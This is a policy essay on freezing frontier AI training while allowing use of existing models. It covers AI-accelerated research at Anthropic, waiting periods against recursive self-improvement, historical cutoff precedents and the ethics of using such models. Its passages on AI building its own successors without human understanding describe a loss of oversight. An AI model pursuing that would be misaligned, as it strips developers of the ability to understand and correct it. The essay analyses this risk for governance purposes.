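Baker and colleagues think that only security features inside chips and the most thorough network taps might make small-scale use of frontier models verifiable. Power sensors aren't accurate enough, and small-scale use can involve too few people to rely on whistleblowers. They suggest that AI systems might eventually inspect confidential work and then have their memories wiped, but it is unclear when such systems will be reliable enough. The inspector, human or AI, would also need a definition of dangerous use. An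 old model could be writing code to train a model that reads hospital scans or to train a forbidden successor, and much of the code could be the same in both cases.

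## Does using today's models help to build the next ones?

Using today's models helps to build the next ones, mainly because AI companies use their own models to write code and run experiments. Customers also help by paying for research and sometimes supplying data, but each customer adds very little. A government could therefore restrict what developers do with models inside their own companies and leave the public's use alone. Anthropic has begun to try a mild version of such a restriction on itself.

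### AI as a worker in AI research

Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its systems in May 2026. The figure leaves out the work of deciding what to build. If an engineer spends a week planning an experiment and Claude writes the program, only Claude's share goes up. In September Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led.

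Neither figure measures how much faster Anthropic develops new models. To estimate this, METR spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported on 5 November that scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR estimates that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

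METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI but called that share very uncertain. If that estimate is right, then without AI's help Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster. METR also warned that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress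 from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Much of the acceleration appears only in models that Anthropic hasn't released. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump with Mythos. Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October. A law that covered only the models companies sell to the public would miss the ones that do most to speed up research.

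Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates than METR did. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

People can also be wrong about whether AI is helping them at all. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers completed 245 tasks in software projects they knew well. The programmers believed afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower (Marcus 2025, *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think*). The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the trial is weak evidence of how much AI helps now, but it is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

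Even if the staff were right about their own work, the company as a whole would speed up much less. Suppose AI makes a fraction c of a project s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole project then goes

1 / ((1 − c) + c/s)

times as fast. If coding is half the work and becomes 12 times faster, the project goes only 1.8 times as fast, because researchers still have to choose experiments, wait for chips and interpret results. An 80% share of the code is therefore compatible with a doubling of the pace.

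### Is the process self-sustaining?

Research on AI would become self-sustaining if each improvement in the models led to a further improvement at least as large. Suppose one unit of progress helps researchers achieve another r units, which then bring r² more, and so on. If r is less than 1, the total is 1/(1 − r). At r = 0.5, AI would double the effect of each advance people make. Progress would still depend on people continuing to make advances unless r reached 1.

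Cunningham and others concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops were not yet self-sustaining. METR's later findings are consistent with that, since Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use the models mainly as assistants. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. It found no major obstacle to progress in algorithms, computation or data over the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident.

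AI could weaken a training limit without becoming self-sustaining. If AI help doubled the rate at which methods improve, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance would fall by a factor of 9 each year instead of 3. A training run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could then match a 10²⁷ FLOP run with today's methods after about 3.1 years instead of 6.3. This only illustrates how large the effect could be, because METR measured the scores of Anthropic's models and not the efficiency of its methods.

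A freeze would weaken the feedback, though, because researchers would be limited to models from before the cutoff date and small new ones. The old models would still speed up research, but the speed-up would grow only as people built better scaffolds or made permitted changes to the weights. A later cutoff would give researchers better models to work with throughout the freeze.

### What users contribute

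Paid use gives AI companies money for chips and researchers. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year when he wrote in 2026. He points out that more revenue means more money for computation. Fast growth also helps a company raise money from investors, who may pay for training long before customers do.

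A single subscription pays for little training. Suppose a customer pays $20 a month and the company spends a tenth of that on training runs, or $24 a year. At MIRI's estimate of about a million dollars for 10²⁴ FLOP, a year of subscriptions from about 42,000 such customers would pay for one run at the limit. A leading model that costs $300 million to develop would require 12.5 million customers. The tenth is an assumption. Calculating the actual share would require knowing not only revenue but also what each customer costs to serve and how the company divides the rest among training, salaries and other expenses.

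A free account uses the company's computing power and brings in no subscription fee. But the company may gain a future subscriber and, if its terms and the user's settings allow it, conversations to train on. Users' corrections and complaints show where a model fails. Still, a company doesn't need any particular user's data. Ten million tokens, or 10,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, can be enough for effective fine-tuning. If 700 million people each held one conversation a week, a company could collect 10,000 conversations in about nine seconds.

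To measure how much the conversations improve the next model, a developer would have to train similar models with and without them and compare the results. Many conversations are repetitive or full of mistakes, and developers can also pay experts for better examples or generate them with older models by distillation.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home sends the maker no money or conversations. The maker may still benefit if outside programmers improve the model and publish their work, or if the model's popularity attracts customers to its paid service. Use of open-weight models probably hurts makers of closed models because, in Todd's view, fierce competition from open source holds prices down.

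| Kind of use | Money for the maker | Data for the maker | Main thing to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid subscription | Revenue, and growth that attracts investors | Conversations, if terms and settings allow | What share of the payment goes into training |
| Free account | None directly, and a cost to serve | Conversations, if terms and settings allow | How much the conversations improve later models |
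| Downloaded open-weight model | None directly | None, unless users share their work | How many users later buy something or publish improvements |

Customers also affect how fast companies release models. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) points out that a company that holds back for a week gives its rivals a chance to win its customers, investors and researchers. A freeze that bound every company would remove much of that pressure. Companies could still earn money from existing models, but they couldn't legally spend it on a large training run until the freeze ended.

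### Anthropic's waiting period

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Unlike a training ban, which leaves capability research with existing models unrestricted, the rule lets training continue.

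Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, his term for AI building its own successors without human involvement or understanding. He thinks this may soon be possible. Companies have used models for years to write data-filtering code and make chips do arithmetic more efficiently, and he doesn't want to ban that. A waiting period would let such work continue while giving people time to study a new model before it helps to build the next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

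Anthropic's 14 days are much shorter than the wait Amodei recommends for the industry. He recommends that Congress require 60 to 90 days at first and let a qualified agency extend this substantially. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he said Anthropic may lengthen its own period over time, and that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting on its successor. UNN attributes the gap to investor pressure to release new models quickly.

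In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He also prefers limits based on a model's abilities to caps on computation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants regulators to block the training or deployment of models that exceed certain levels of capability without a matching improvement in safety, but that he proposes no specific levels.

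### How much time would it buy?

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks the 14-day wait is almost worthless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would lead to a model nobody could control. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, the six waits would delay that model by only 84 days. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop whether or not its competitors do.

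His figure of 84 days overstates the delay to Anthropic, because its researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. If the new model would let them work 20% faster than the old one, two weeks with the old model accomplish as much as 11.7 days with the new one. The wait then sets them back only 2.3 days, or 14 days over six generations. A 90-day wait would set them back 15 days per generation. The delay would be much longer if a new model were several times as useful as the last, which is the case Amodei worries about most.

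The wait could still make development safer if Anthropic used the time to find faults in the new model. Outsiders can't easily confirm that it does, or that it follows the rule. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between capability research and exempt safety research. The two kinds of research overlap, since a better way to correct a model's mistakes could make it both safer and more useful.

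A proposal published earlier in November would avoid some of that difficulty. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers send an auditor a hash of each new version's weights, then use that version only for safety testing until a waiting period ends. The wait would start at 10 days and could rise to 90. Because the rule would block nearly all internal use, the auditor wouldn't have to judge the purpose of each research project, but somebody would still have to detect secret use. Developers could keep training the same model during the wait, because annawang worries that delaying training would only store up progress for later.

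The post also cites the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the idea of letting only models trained at least nine months earlier help with AI research. That resembles a use-only policy that applies just to AI research and has a cutoff date that moves forward every day.

Combining a waiting period with a training freeze would achieve little. Once developers stopped training frontier models, the last waiting period would end within 90 days, and they could then use every existing model for research. Governments that wanted to stop developers from using existing models to improve training methods would need a lasting ban on that use, or restrictions on the research itself like those in the MIRI draft.

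### The delayed training run

Anthropic also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This restricts training directly, though the delay is short and voluntary. Amodei said the company wanted to improve its security and the new model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. He said no actual or suspected incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied by January. During the delay, the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

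Some critics doubt that Anthropic gave up much. Tech Trenches notes that the company's stock-market filing of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and listed safety measures among the risks to investors. Outsiders never saw the original schedule, so they can't check how far the date moved. The blog says the delay probably happened, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

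Others worry less about the delay than about the laws Amodei wants. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who says that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would control AI, and that large companies would write the rules. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei never says whether he would support a pause if every relevant country and company joined it. If he would, his disagreement with the supporters of a freeze is mostly about whether other countries would take part.

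### Could a waiting period bind people who run downloaded weights?

A waiting period works only if a company can keep a new model away from its own researchers. Once the weights are public, anybody can use the model for AI research as soon as they download it. Amodei's proposed law wouldn't prohibit most people from doing this, since it would apply only to frontier companies.

A government could avoid much of this problem by requiring developers to file the hash of a new open-weight model with an auditor, then wait 90 days before releasing the weights. The rule would not stop leaks, and it would not apply to developers in countries that hadn't adopted it.

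Even without such a rule, a wait of 60 to 90 days would only slightly reduce frontier companies' lead over people who use open-weight models, which trail the best closed models by about four to eight months according to recent estimates. But under a nine-month rule, a newly published model could be better for research than any that Anthropic's own staff were allowed to use, although Anthropic would still have far more chips for testing the results.

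A lasting ban on using old models for AI research would be much harder to enforce against people who run their own copies, since much of that research can be done on a few chips that nobody monitors. But their research would probably speed up less than Anthropic's. Anthropic, the company METR studied, has expert researchers, enormous computing power and models better than any the public can download, so its doubling of progress may not apply to a hobbyist with a copy of Kimi K3.

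## What happened when other laws allowed existing stock but banned new production?

Governments have several times let people keep using existing stock of something while banning or discouraging new production. Four cases are well documented: embryonic stem cells, machine guns, ozone-damaging coolants, and ivory. The cutoff lasted best for machine guns, which the government had been registering for half a century before the cutoff. It lasted worst for stem cells, because laboratories elsewhere soon made better ones.

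### Stem cells in the United States

Researchers hope to repair damaged organs with embryonic stem cells, which can turn into almost any kind of cell in the body. A laboratory takes the cells from an embryo a few days old, which destroys the embryo, and grows them into a cell line, a population that can keep dividing for months or years. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would pay for research on existing lines but not on new ones, because he didn't want public money to encourage the destruction of more embryos. The policy restricted only federal funding, so private laboratories could still make and use new lines.

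A line qualified if a laboratory had begun deriving it by 9 p.m. Washington time that evening. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001), more than 60 lines already existed. But Johnson's *Stem Cell Research* (2001), a briefing for Congress, pointed out that a government report two months earlier had counted only about 30. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research, then contacted laboratories around the world. In its update of 27 August, NIH (2001) listed 64 lines at ten laboratories in five countries. It relied on the laboratories' signed assurances that they had started in time.

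American researchers could not use most of the lines. Johnson and Williams (2009) report in *Stem Cell Research*, a later briefing for Congress, that the official register grew to 78 lines, of which only 21 were available. Six institutions held 38 of the others but couldn't supply any, for scientific, regulatory or legal reasons. Another 17 lines failed to grow properly. NIH's 2004 register page, *Information on Eligibility Criteria for Federal Funding of Research*, warned that the agency had not independently verified the suppliers' information.

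The 21 available lines also became outdated. Laboratories had made them with 1990s techniques, and Johnson and Williams describe them as genetically unstable and harder to work with than newer ones. They had all grown on mouse cells, which might pass viruses to a patient. Other laboratories kept making lines, and by January 2006 a survey had counted 414 in at least 20 countries. American scientists who wanted to use the new lines had to build separate laboratories without federal money.

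Congress voted twice to lift the restriction, and Bush vetoed both bills. Obama's *Executive Order 13505* ended the policy on 9 March 2009, after seven and a half years. Research had continued under the policy, and NIH's annual spending on human embryonic stem cells rose from $24 million in 2004 to $88 million in 2008. But the policy restricted that money to ageing cell lines while a growing number of better lines were ineligible, and this did more than anything else to turn scientists against it.

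The cutoff also gave the owners of existing lines an advantage. At a US Senate hearing, one speaker complained that it handed "monopoly power" to the ten organisations that held them. Some people also suspected a rush before the cutoff. The Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, reported that officials were to investigate claims that Reliance, an Indian company with seven lines on the list, had produced an unusually large number of embryos just before Bush's announcement.

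### Germany's cutoff moved by five years

Germany had banned the destruction of embryos for research in 1990, so its scientists could get embryonic stem cells only by importing them. The Stem Cell Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Stammzellgesetz*, 2002) prohibits importing or using these cells without a permit, with a penalty of up to three years in prison. Scientists could get permits for important research on lines that laboratories abroad had derived before 1 January 2002. Parliament passed the Act in April 2002, after the cutoff date, so foreign laboratories could not rush to derive new lines in time. The Act's stated purpose was to prevent German demand from causing the destruction of embryos in other countries.

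Six years later, members of parliament from several parties introduced a bill to move the cutoff to 1 May 2007. Röspel, Aigner and colleagues (2008), who were among them, argued that far fewer of the old lines were still available and that these had limited scientific value because laboratories had grown them in poor conditions. Laboratories abroad had made several hundred new lines in the meantime. Parliament approved the change by 346 votes to 228, according to ENN's *German lawmakers ease limits on stem cell research*. *Germany allows more stem-cell use* (2008) reported that the change raised the number of lines open to German scientists from 40 to 400.

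The sponsors again chose a date in the past. They wanted it to fall before 9 May 2007, when a parliamentary committee held a hearing on the Act, so that nobody would have made lines in the hope of a new cutoff. They rejected a rolling date, such as one always a year in the past, because a foreign laboratory could then make a line knowing that Germans would soon be allowed to buy it. The same objection applies to letting only models older than nine months help with AI research, but it matters less there because that rule is only meant to delay the use of new models.

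Kollek, an expert parliament consulted, objected that moving the date would substantially change the 2002 compromise. Supporters of the Act had accepted research on old lines on the understanding that German demand would never justify new ones. The 2007 date was still in the Act after the 2017 amendment, so the second cutoff has lasted longer than the first.

### Machine guns in the United States

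The United States has required owners to register machine guns since 1934. In 1986 Congress barred civilians from acquiring new ones. The federal regulation *Transfer and possession of machine guns* (eCFR) allows a private person to own or sell a machine gun only if somebody lawfully possessed it before 19 May 1986. Manufacturers can still supply new guns to the armed forces, the police and licensed dealers.

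The civilian stock of machine guns has shrunk slowly. Officials found 182,619 transferable machine guns when they audited the register in November 2007, according to Small Arms Review's *182,619*. It puts the number in 1986 at about 250,000. If that estimate is right, the stock fell by 27% in 21 years, or about 1.5% a year.

Prices rose steeply. According to the Boise Gun Club, an M16 rifle cost about $1,200 in 1986 and $25,000 to $40,000 in 2024, while consumer prices overall nearly tripled. A gun club is a weak source, but OutdoorHub's *A Beginner's Guide to American Machine Gun Ownership* also gives about $20,000 and up for the best examples. The law did not cause all of the rise. Ianamico, who writes about the history of these weapons, describes a dealer's chart that already showed prices climbing between 1965 and 1979.

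This cutoff has held for 40 years, probably mainly because officials can look up a gun in the register and see whether it was legal before the date. Owners also have a financial reason to support the rule, since their guns would lose most of their value if Congress allowed new ones.

However, the law was never meant to end production. According to Guns & Ammo, 630,019 machine guns are registered in the country, more than three times the number that civilians could trade in 2007. Ordinary buyers can't have most of the others. An AI treaty with a similar exemption for governments would defeat its own purpose, because a dangerous model would be just as dangerous if an army had trained it.

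### Coolants that damage the ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chemicals called CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, rich countries agreed to stop making them, and developing countries had until 2010. The European Union ended production in 1995 and the United States in 1996, with exceptions for essential uses and for export to poorer countries. People could keep their old equipment. The Minnesota Daily reported that American officials expected stockpiles and recycled coolant to meet the remaining demand.

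Smugglers met much of the demand for CFCs. The chemicals were scarce in rich countries but still cheap to make elsewhere, so smuggling them brought a good profit. *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs*, by the European industry body EFCTC, cites an estimate of up to 38,000 tons a year in the mid-1990s, equal to 20% of the legal trade. Down To Earth's *The ozone piracy* put smuggled supplies at as much as 30% of the American market for CFC-12, the usual coolant in cars. Smuggling figures are always rough, and the industry had an interest in high ones because it sold the replacements.

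Allowing the sale of recycled CFCs made it easier to smuggle new ones. EIA, an environmental group that investigates the illegal trade, lists unrestricted sales of recycled CFCs among the loopholes that let it grow. Recycled and new CFCs are the same substance, so customs officers had to rely on the label to tell them apart. In one case, a German company declared newly made Chinese CFCs as recycled. Process Engineering's *CFC smuggling ring broken by EU* (2000) reports that the ring had imported over 1,000 tonnes before investigators seized 150 tonnes at Rotterdam. According to Down To Earth, a Spanish environmental group accused two other firms of mixing water vapour into new Russian CFCs so that they would pass for used ones.

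Governments later closed part of the gap through the treaty, which now requires each country to license imports and exports of these chemicals, whether new, used, recycled or reclaimed (EIA, 2025). By then much of the smuggling had moved to developing countries, where the United Nations estimated it at up to 14,000 tonnes in 2006. Investigators found factories using newly made CFC-11, a related chemical, years after production was supposed to have ended everywhere, according to VASA's *Crackdown on illegal CFCs*.

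The treaty still ended the great majority of CFC production. Smuggling slowed the change, partly by taking business from the companies that made substitutes, but did not reverse it. Most of the trouble arose because factories in some countries could legally keep producing CFCs for years, and nobody could easily tell their product from the permitted stock.

### The ivory sale of 2008

Ivory is the least similar of the four cases, because governments started with a ban and then let some old stock back onto the market. Countries banned international trade in ivory in 1989, but in 2008 they allowed a single sale of 108 tonnes from African government stockpiles to buyers in China and Japan. Supporters hoped legal ivory would take customers away from poachers.

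Solomon Hsiang and Nitin Sekar concluded in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?* (2016) that the sale had the opposite effect. They used records from a programme in which rangers at 77 sites in Africa and Asia report the elephant carcasses they find and how each animal died. The programme's measure of poaching is simple:

share killed illegally = carcasses of illegally killed elephants ÷ all carcasses found.

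Hsiang and Sekar found that this share jumped in 2008 and stayed higher. NBER's *Did a Legal Ivory Sale Increase Smuggling and Poaching?* reports their estimate that illegal ivory production rose by 66%. PBS reports that seizures of ivory leaving Africa rose from 4.8 to 8.4 per country per year. Hsiang and Sekar found no similar change in natural elephant deaths, the poaching of other species or Chinese purchases of other precious materials.

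Princeton University's *After legal-ivory experiment, black markets thrive from greater demand, less risk* (2016) summarises two suggested explanations. Legal ivory may have attracted new customers and made illegal ivory easier to hide, since a carved tusk from a poached elephant looks like any other.

Other researchers dispute whether there was a jump at all. The economists Quy-Toan Do, Andrei Levchenko and Lin Ma replied on a World Bank blog that it came from the small sites. Hsiang and Sekar gave each site equal weight, but 24 of the 77 averaged fewer than three carcasses, while seven large sites accounted for 51.5% of the illegally killed elephants in the data. If one elephant is poached instead of dying naturally, the poached share rises by 50 percentage points at a site with two carcasses, but by a third of a point at a site with 300. The jump disappeared when the statistician Fiona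 Underwood weighted the data by carcass numbers.

The monitoring programme's technical advisers also rejected the finding, in CITES's *A Statement from the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group*. CITES, the treaty that governs trade in endangered species, had approved the sale. Hsiang and Sekar (2016) defended their analysis in *Evidence Should Be Used in Global Management of Endangered Species*. In *Response*, Biggs, Smith and colleagues (2023), including Underwood, deny that the evidence for ivory bans is unequivocal.

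Carcass weights are more relevant to a claim about the total supply of illegal ivory, because they describe what happened to elephants overall, while equal weights describe what happened at a typical site. This favours the critics. But a single sale can't show much either way, because many other things changed in 2008. Even if the critics are right that poaching didn't jump, supporters of the sale had hoped it would fall.

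### How model weights compare

| Stock | Does it wear out? | Can people copy it? | Can they tell old from new? | Did the cutoff hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell lines | Yes, many failed or deteriorated | Yes, by growing more cells, but imperfectly | Only from the laboratory's records | No, the US dropped it and Germany moved it |
| Machine guns | Slowly | Not legally | Yes, from a register older than the cutoff | Yes, since 1986 |
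| CFCs | Yes, equipment leaks and breaks down | No, but they can recycle it | Hardly | Mostly, with a great deal of smuggling |
| Ivory | Hardly | No | Not by looking | Governments made an exception in 2008 |
| Model weights | No | Yes, perfectly | Yes for exact copies, if someone recorded their hashes in time | No government has tried |

The laws on CFCs and machine guns could allow the old stock partly because it would shrink every year. Refrigerators break down, and the number of transferable guns falls. Model weights don't become scarcer in this way. A file from 2026 will work just as well in 2046 on any computer that can run it, and a model with a thousand users can later have a hundred million. Governments that accept some danger from existing models at the cutoff can't expect it to fade as the models age, and it may grow as chips become cheaper and people build better scaffolds.

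The durability of AI models should help a cutoff last. Germany moved its date because the old cell lines were failing and better ones existed abroad, and only the second reason could apply to AI. Old models would still come to seem outdated, though letting them retrieve new information would slow this. If every important country stopped training large models, there would be no better ones abroad. If only some did, their companies would probably take much less time than German scientists did to demand a later date, because AI models improve so quickly.

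Prices would also differ. M16s became expensive because no new ones could enter the civilian market, but an open-weight model can be copied for almost nothing, so its users would pay only for computing power. Closed models are more like the stem cell lines of 2001, because a few organisations own them and can decide who gets access and at what price.

CFC smugglers made money by selling more of a substance that people already had. Nobody would need to smuggle a copy of a public model, so the profit would come from a model better than the permitted ones, possibly passed off as a modified old one. Large data centres that legally run old models could hide forbidden training, much as a legal ivory market might hide poached tusks. However, the dispute over the 2008 ivory sale makes it weak evidence of how strong that effect would be.

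A register would help only if governments set it up early. American officials could check guns against records dating back to 1934, while NIH had to assemble its list of cell lines after the announcement and take the suppliers' word for the dates. For AI, governments would have to collect the hashes of existing models before anyone knew the cutoff.

Moving the cutoff date later would be far more serious for AI than it was for stem cells. When Germany moved its cutoff, scientists gained access to about 360 more cell lines, which endangered nobody. Moving an AI cutoff by five years would legalise every model trained in those five years, possibly including the ones the policy was meant to prevent. If developers thought a government might do this, they would have a reason to keep training wherever they could and wait for the law to change.

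## Is it wrong to use a model that it was wrong to make?

Many people who want AI companies to stop training more powerful models use the existing ones every day. A use-only policy would let them carry on. But if it was wrong to make those models, it may also be wrong to use them. The argument has four steps:

1. It was wrong to make the model.
2. Anyone who uses the model encourages developers to make more, expresses approval of what they did, takes a benefit from the wrong, or continues it.
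3. It is wrong to do any of these things.
4. So it is wrong to use the model.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the argument succeeds only if at least one of the four links in premise 2 both exists and is wrong. Nearly every user takes a benefit, for example, but many people doubt that this is wrong. Encouraging a wrong is usually wrong, but some users may not encourage one.

### Users and makers of stem cells

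Philosophers and lawyers argued about the same question in the debate over embryonic stem cells. Most scientists who study these cells get them from existing lines and never destroy an embryo themselves. Someone who thinks it is wrong to destroy embryos can still ask whether it is wrong to use the cells. The American funding policy of 2001 assumed that using them need not be wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Stem Cell Research* quotes the legal scholar John Robertson's 1999 view that scientists are not responsible for an embryo's destruction if their plans "had no effect on whether the original immoral derivation occurred". Similarly, nobody holds surgeons responsible for a murder because they transplant the victim's organs. By Robertson's test, someone who started using a model after its release is not responsible for its training.

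Andrew Siegel objected that a laboratory may derive cells to supply researchers in general. No single researcher's plans then affect the laboratory's decision, but together the researchers create the demand. In his view, they avoid complicity only if the laboratory would have derived the cells without outside demand.

Ronald Green took up the same problem. Green (2002), in *Benefiting from ‘Evil’*, asked when someone who benefits from a wrong becomes an accomplice in it. He argued that it is normally wrong to accept the benefit under any of three conditions:

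- the wrongdoer acted as the beneficiary's agent;
- accepting the benefit directly encourages people to repeat the wrong;
- accepting it makes a wrongful practice seem legitimate.

Green concluded that opponents of embryo destruction could use most stem cell lines without blame, because those lines came from spare embryos that fertility clinics had made for people who wanted children and would mostly have thrown away.

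That defence doesn't carry over well to AI. Spare embryos are a by-product of fertility treatment, but AI companies train models for people to use, and few would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one without expecting customers. A commercial developer therefore fails Siegel's test, and a paying customer may meet Green's second condition.

In 1999 President Clinton's National Bioethics Advisory Commission recommended that the federal government fund both the derivation and the use of cells from embryos left over from fertility treatment. One reason was that researchers who derive cells learn things that researchers who only receive them do not. But the commission thought deriving cells from these embryos was acceptable, so its report gives little guidance to someone deciding whether to use something they think was wrong to make.

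Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin propose a more general test in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They estimate how much blame someone deserves for contributing to another person's wrong with a rough formula:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is the contributor's responsibility for her own act, which depends on how freely she acted and what she knew. B is the badness of the wrong, C is how much she contributed to it, and S is how far she shared the wrongdoer's purpose. C is zero for someone who starts using a model after its release, because nobody can contribute to a training run that has already finished. Lepora and Goodin distinguish complicity from condoning a wrong and from keeping company with wrongdoers, neither of which has to involve any contribution. C can be above zero for the next model, where it depends mostly on how much the user pays.

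### Does one customer make a difference?

One objection is that a single subscription is too small to matter to a company with millions of customers. Shelly Kagan answers this kind of objection in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) with the example of a butcher who orders 25 more chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 birds. A customer who doesn't know which purchase will trigger the order should therefore expect each purchase to cause one more chicken to be raised, on average.

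The same reasoning applies to subscriptions. Under the assumptions in the earlier section on AI research, a year of payments from 12.5 million subscribers would pay for one leading model, so each subscriber is responsible on average for one 12.5-millionth of a training run. Supporters of a freeze think a training run could kill everyone. If each run had a one in 1,000 chance of killing 8 billion people, the expected toll would be 8 million deaths per run, or about 0.64 per subscriber each year. If the chance were one in a million, the figure would be 0.00064. Both probabilities are illustrative, and people who disagree about the risk will also disagree about whether subscribing is wrong.

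Mark Budolfson argues that Kagan's reasoning exaggerates the effect of one purchase, because real supply chains have slack that absorbs small changes in demand. AI companies have a lot of slack, since investors pay for much of the training in advance. A company that lost 1% of its customers would probably train its next model anyway. But investors watch revenue closely, so the slack only makes the effect of one customer harder to trace.

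An effective freeze would weaken this link far more than slack does, because it would bar developers from spending subscription money on large training runs. They could still save the money until the freeze ended, or spend it on lobbying to end the freeze early. But a subscription would do much less to bring about the next model than it does now, so a use-only policy removes part of the moral case against the use it permits.

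### Approval and benefit

Some critics of stem cell research argued that scientists could be complicit in a wrong they did not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes James Burtchaell's view that associating with a wrong can symbolise acquiescence in it. It also cites Larry May's view that people who fail to distance themselves from a wrong incur a moral taint, for which they should feel shame.

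Surgeons who transplant a murder victim's organs don't seem to approve of murder, so benefiting from a wrong can't be enough to express approval of it. Critics reply that murder is illegal and almost universally condemned, whereas destroying embryos was legal and much of society accepted it. Siegel imagined a society that allows people to kill members of one ethnic group and offers the victims' tissue to researchers. Researchers who took the tissue could hardly protest the killings properly.

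AI training is also legal and widely accepted, so on this view people who object to it have more reason to say so, but that doesn't mean they must stop using the models. A campaigner who uses a chatbot to draft a letter calling for a ban on training isn't signaling approval of it. A government that announced a national contract with the chatbot's maker would find it much harder to claim that it disapproved.

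The Catholic Church has long faced this problem because some vaccines depend on cell lines that scientists grew from fetuses aborted decades ago. In December 2020 the Vatican said Catholics could take such vaccines against Covid-19 when no others were available. It added that doing so did not imply approval of abortion and urged drug companies to develop alternatives.

Catholic moralists also ask how far removed the user is from the wrongdoing. *Embryonic stem cell research off limits*, a 2006 Catholic Health Association analysis, considered separately whether Catholic hospitals could do research with cells that others had derived and whether they could offer treatments that resulted from such research. By the same logic, a patient whose doctor uses software built on an AI model is further removed from the making of the model than the company that sells the software.

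In *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), Daniel Butt argues that people who involuntarily benefit from an injustice can owe compensation to its victims, even if they did nothing to cause it. He reasons that they can't consistently condemn the injustice while keeping what they gained from it and leaving the victims uncompensated. Critics reply that an innocent beneficiary has no more duty to help than anyone else who could help as easily.

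Even if Butt is right, his argument supports paying the victims more directly than it supports avoiding the model. A novelist whose books were used without permission to train a chatbot would gain little if someone stopped using it, but could gain something if that person or the developer paid her. His argument also applies only if there are identifiable victims, which depends on why it was wrong to make the model.

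### If the wrong was a gamble

Many supporters of a freeze think developers act wrongly because they risk people's lives without consent. Suppose a developer trained a model that had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and no disaster followed. The developer still behaved recklessly, like a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone. But someone who uses the model afterwards doesn't create that risk, just as someone who eats the groceries the driver brought home doesn't endanger anyone.

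The risk doesn't end with training, however, if the finished model can still do serious harm. OpenAI classes GPT-6 Astra as critically dangerous in cyberattacks and keeps it behind filters and monitoring. Someone who runs such a model without those protections takes a new risk with other people's safety, whoever trained it. The objection here is that the use is dangerous, and it would apply equally if everyone had consented to the model's creation.

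A lucky outcome also doesn't show that the gamble was reasonable. Suppose one person thinks each frontier training run has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and another thinks the chance is 0.01%. The first would put the chance of ten runs without a disaster at about 90%, and the second at 99.9%, so ten safe runs provide almost no evidence about who was right. If the public concludes that every gamble that turned out well was acceptable, developers will expect the same forgiveness next time.

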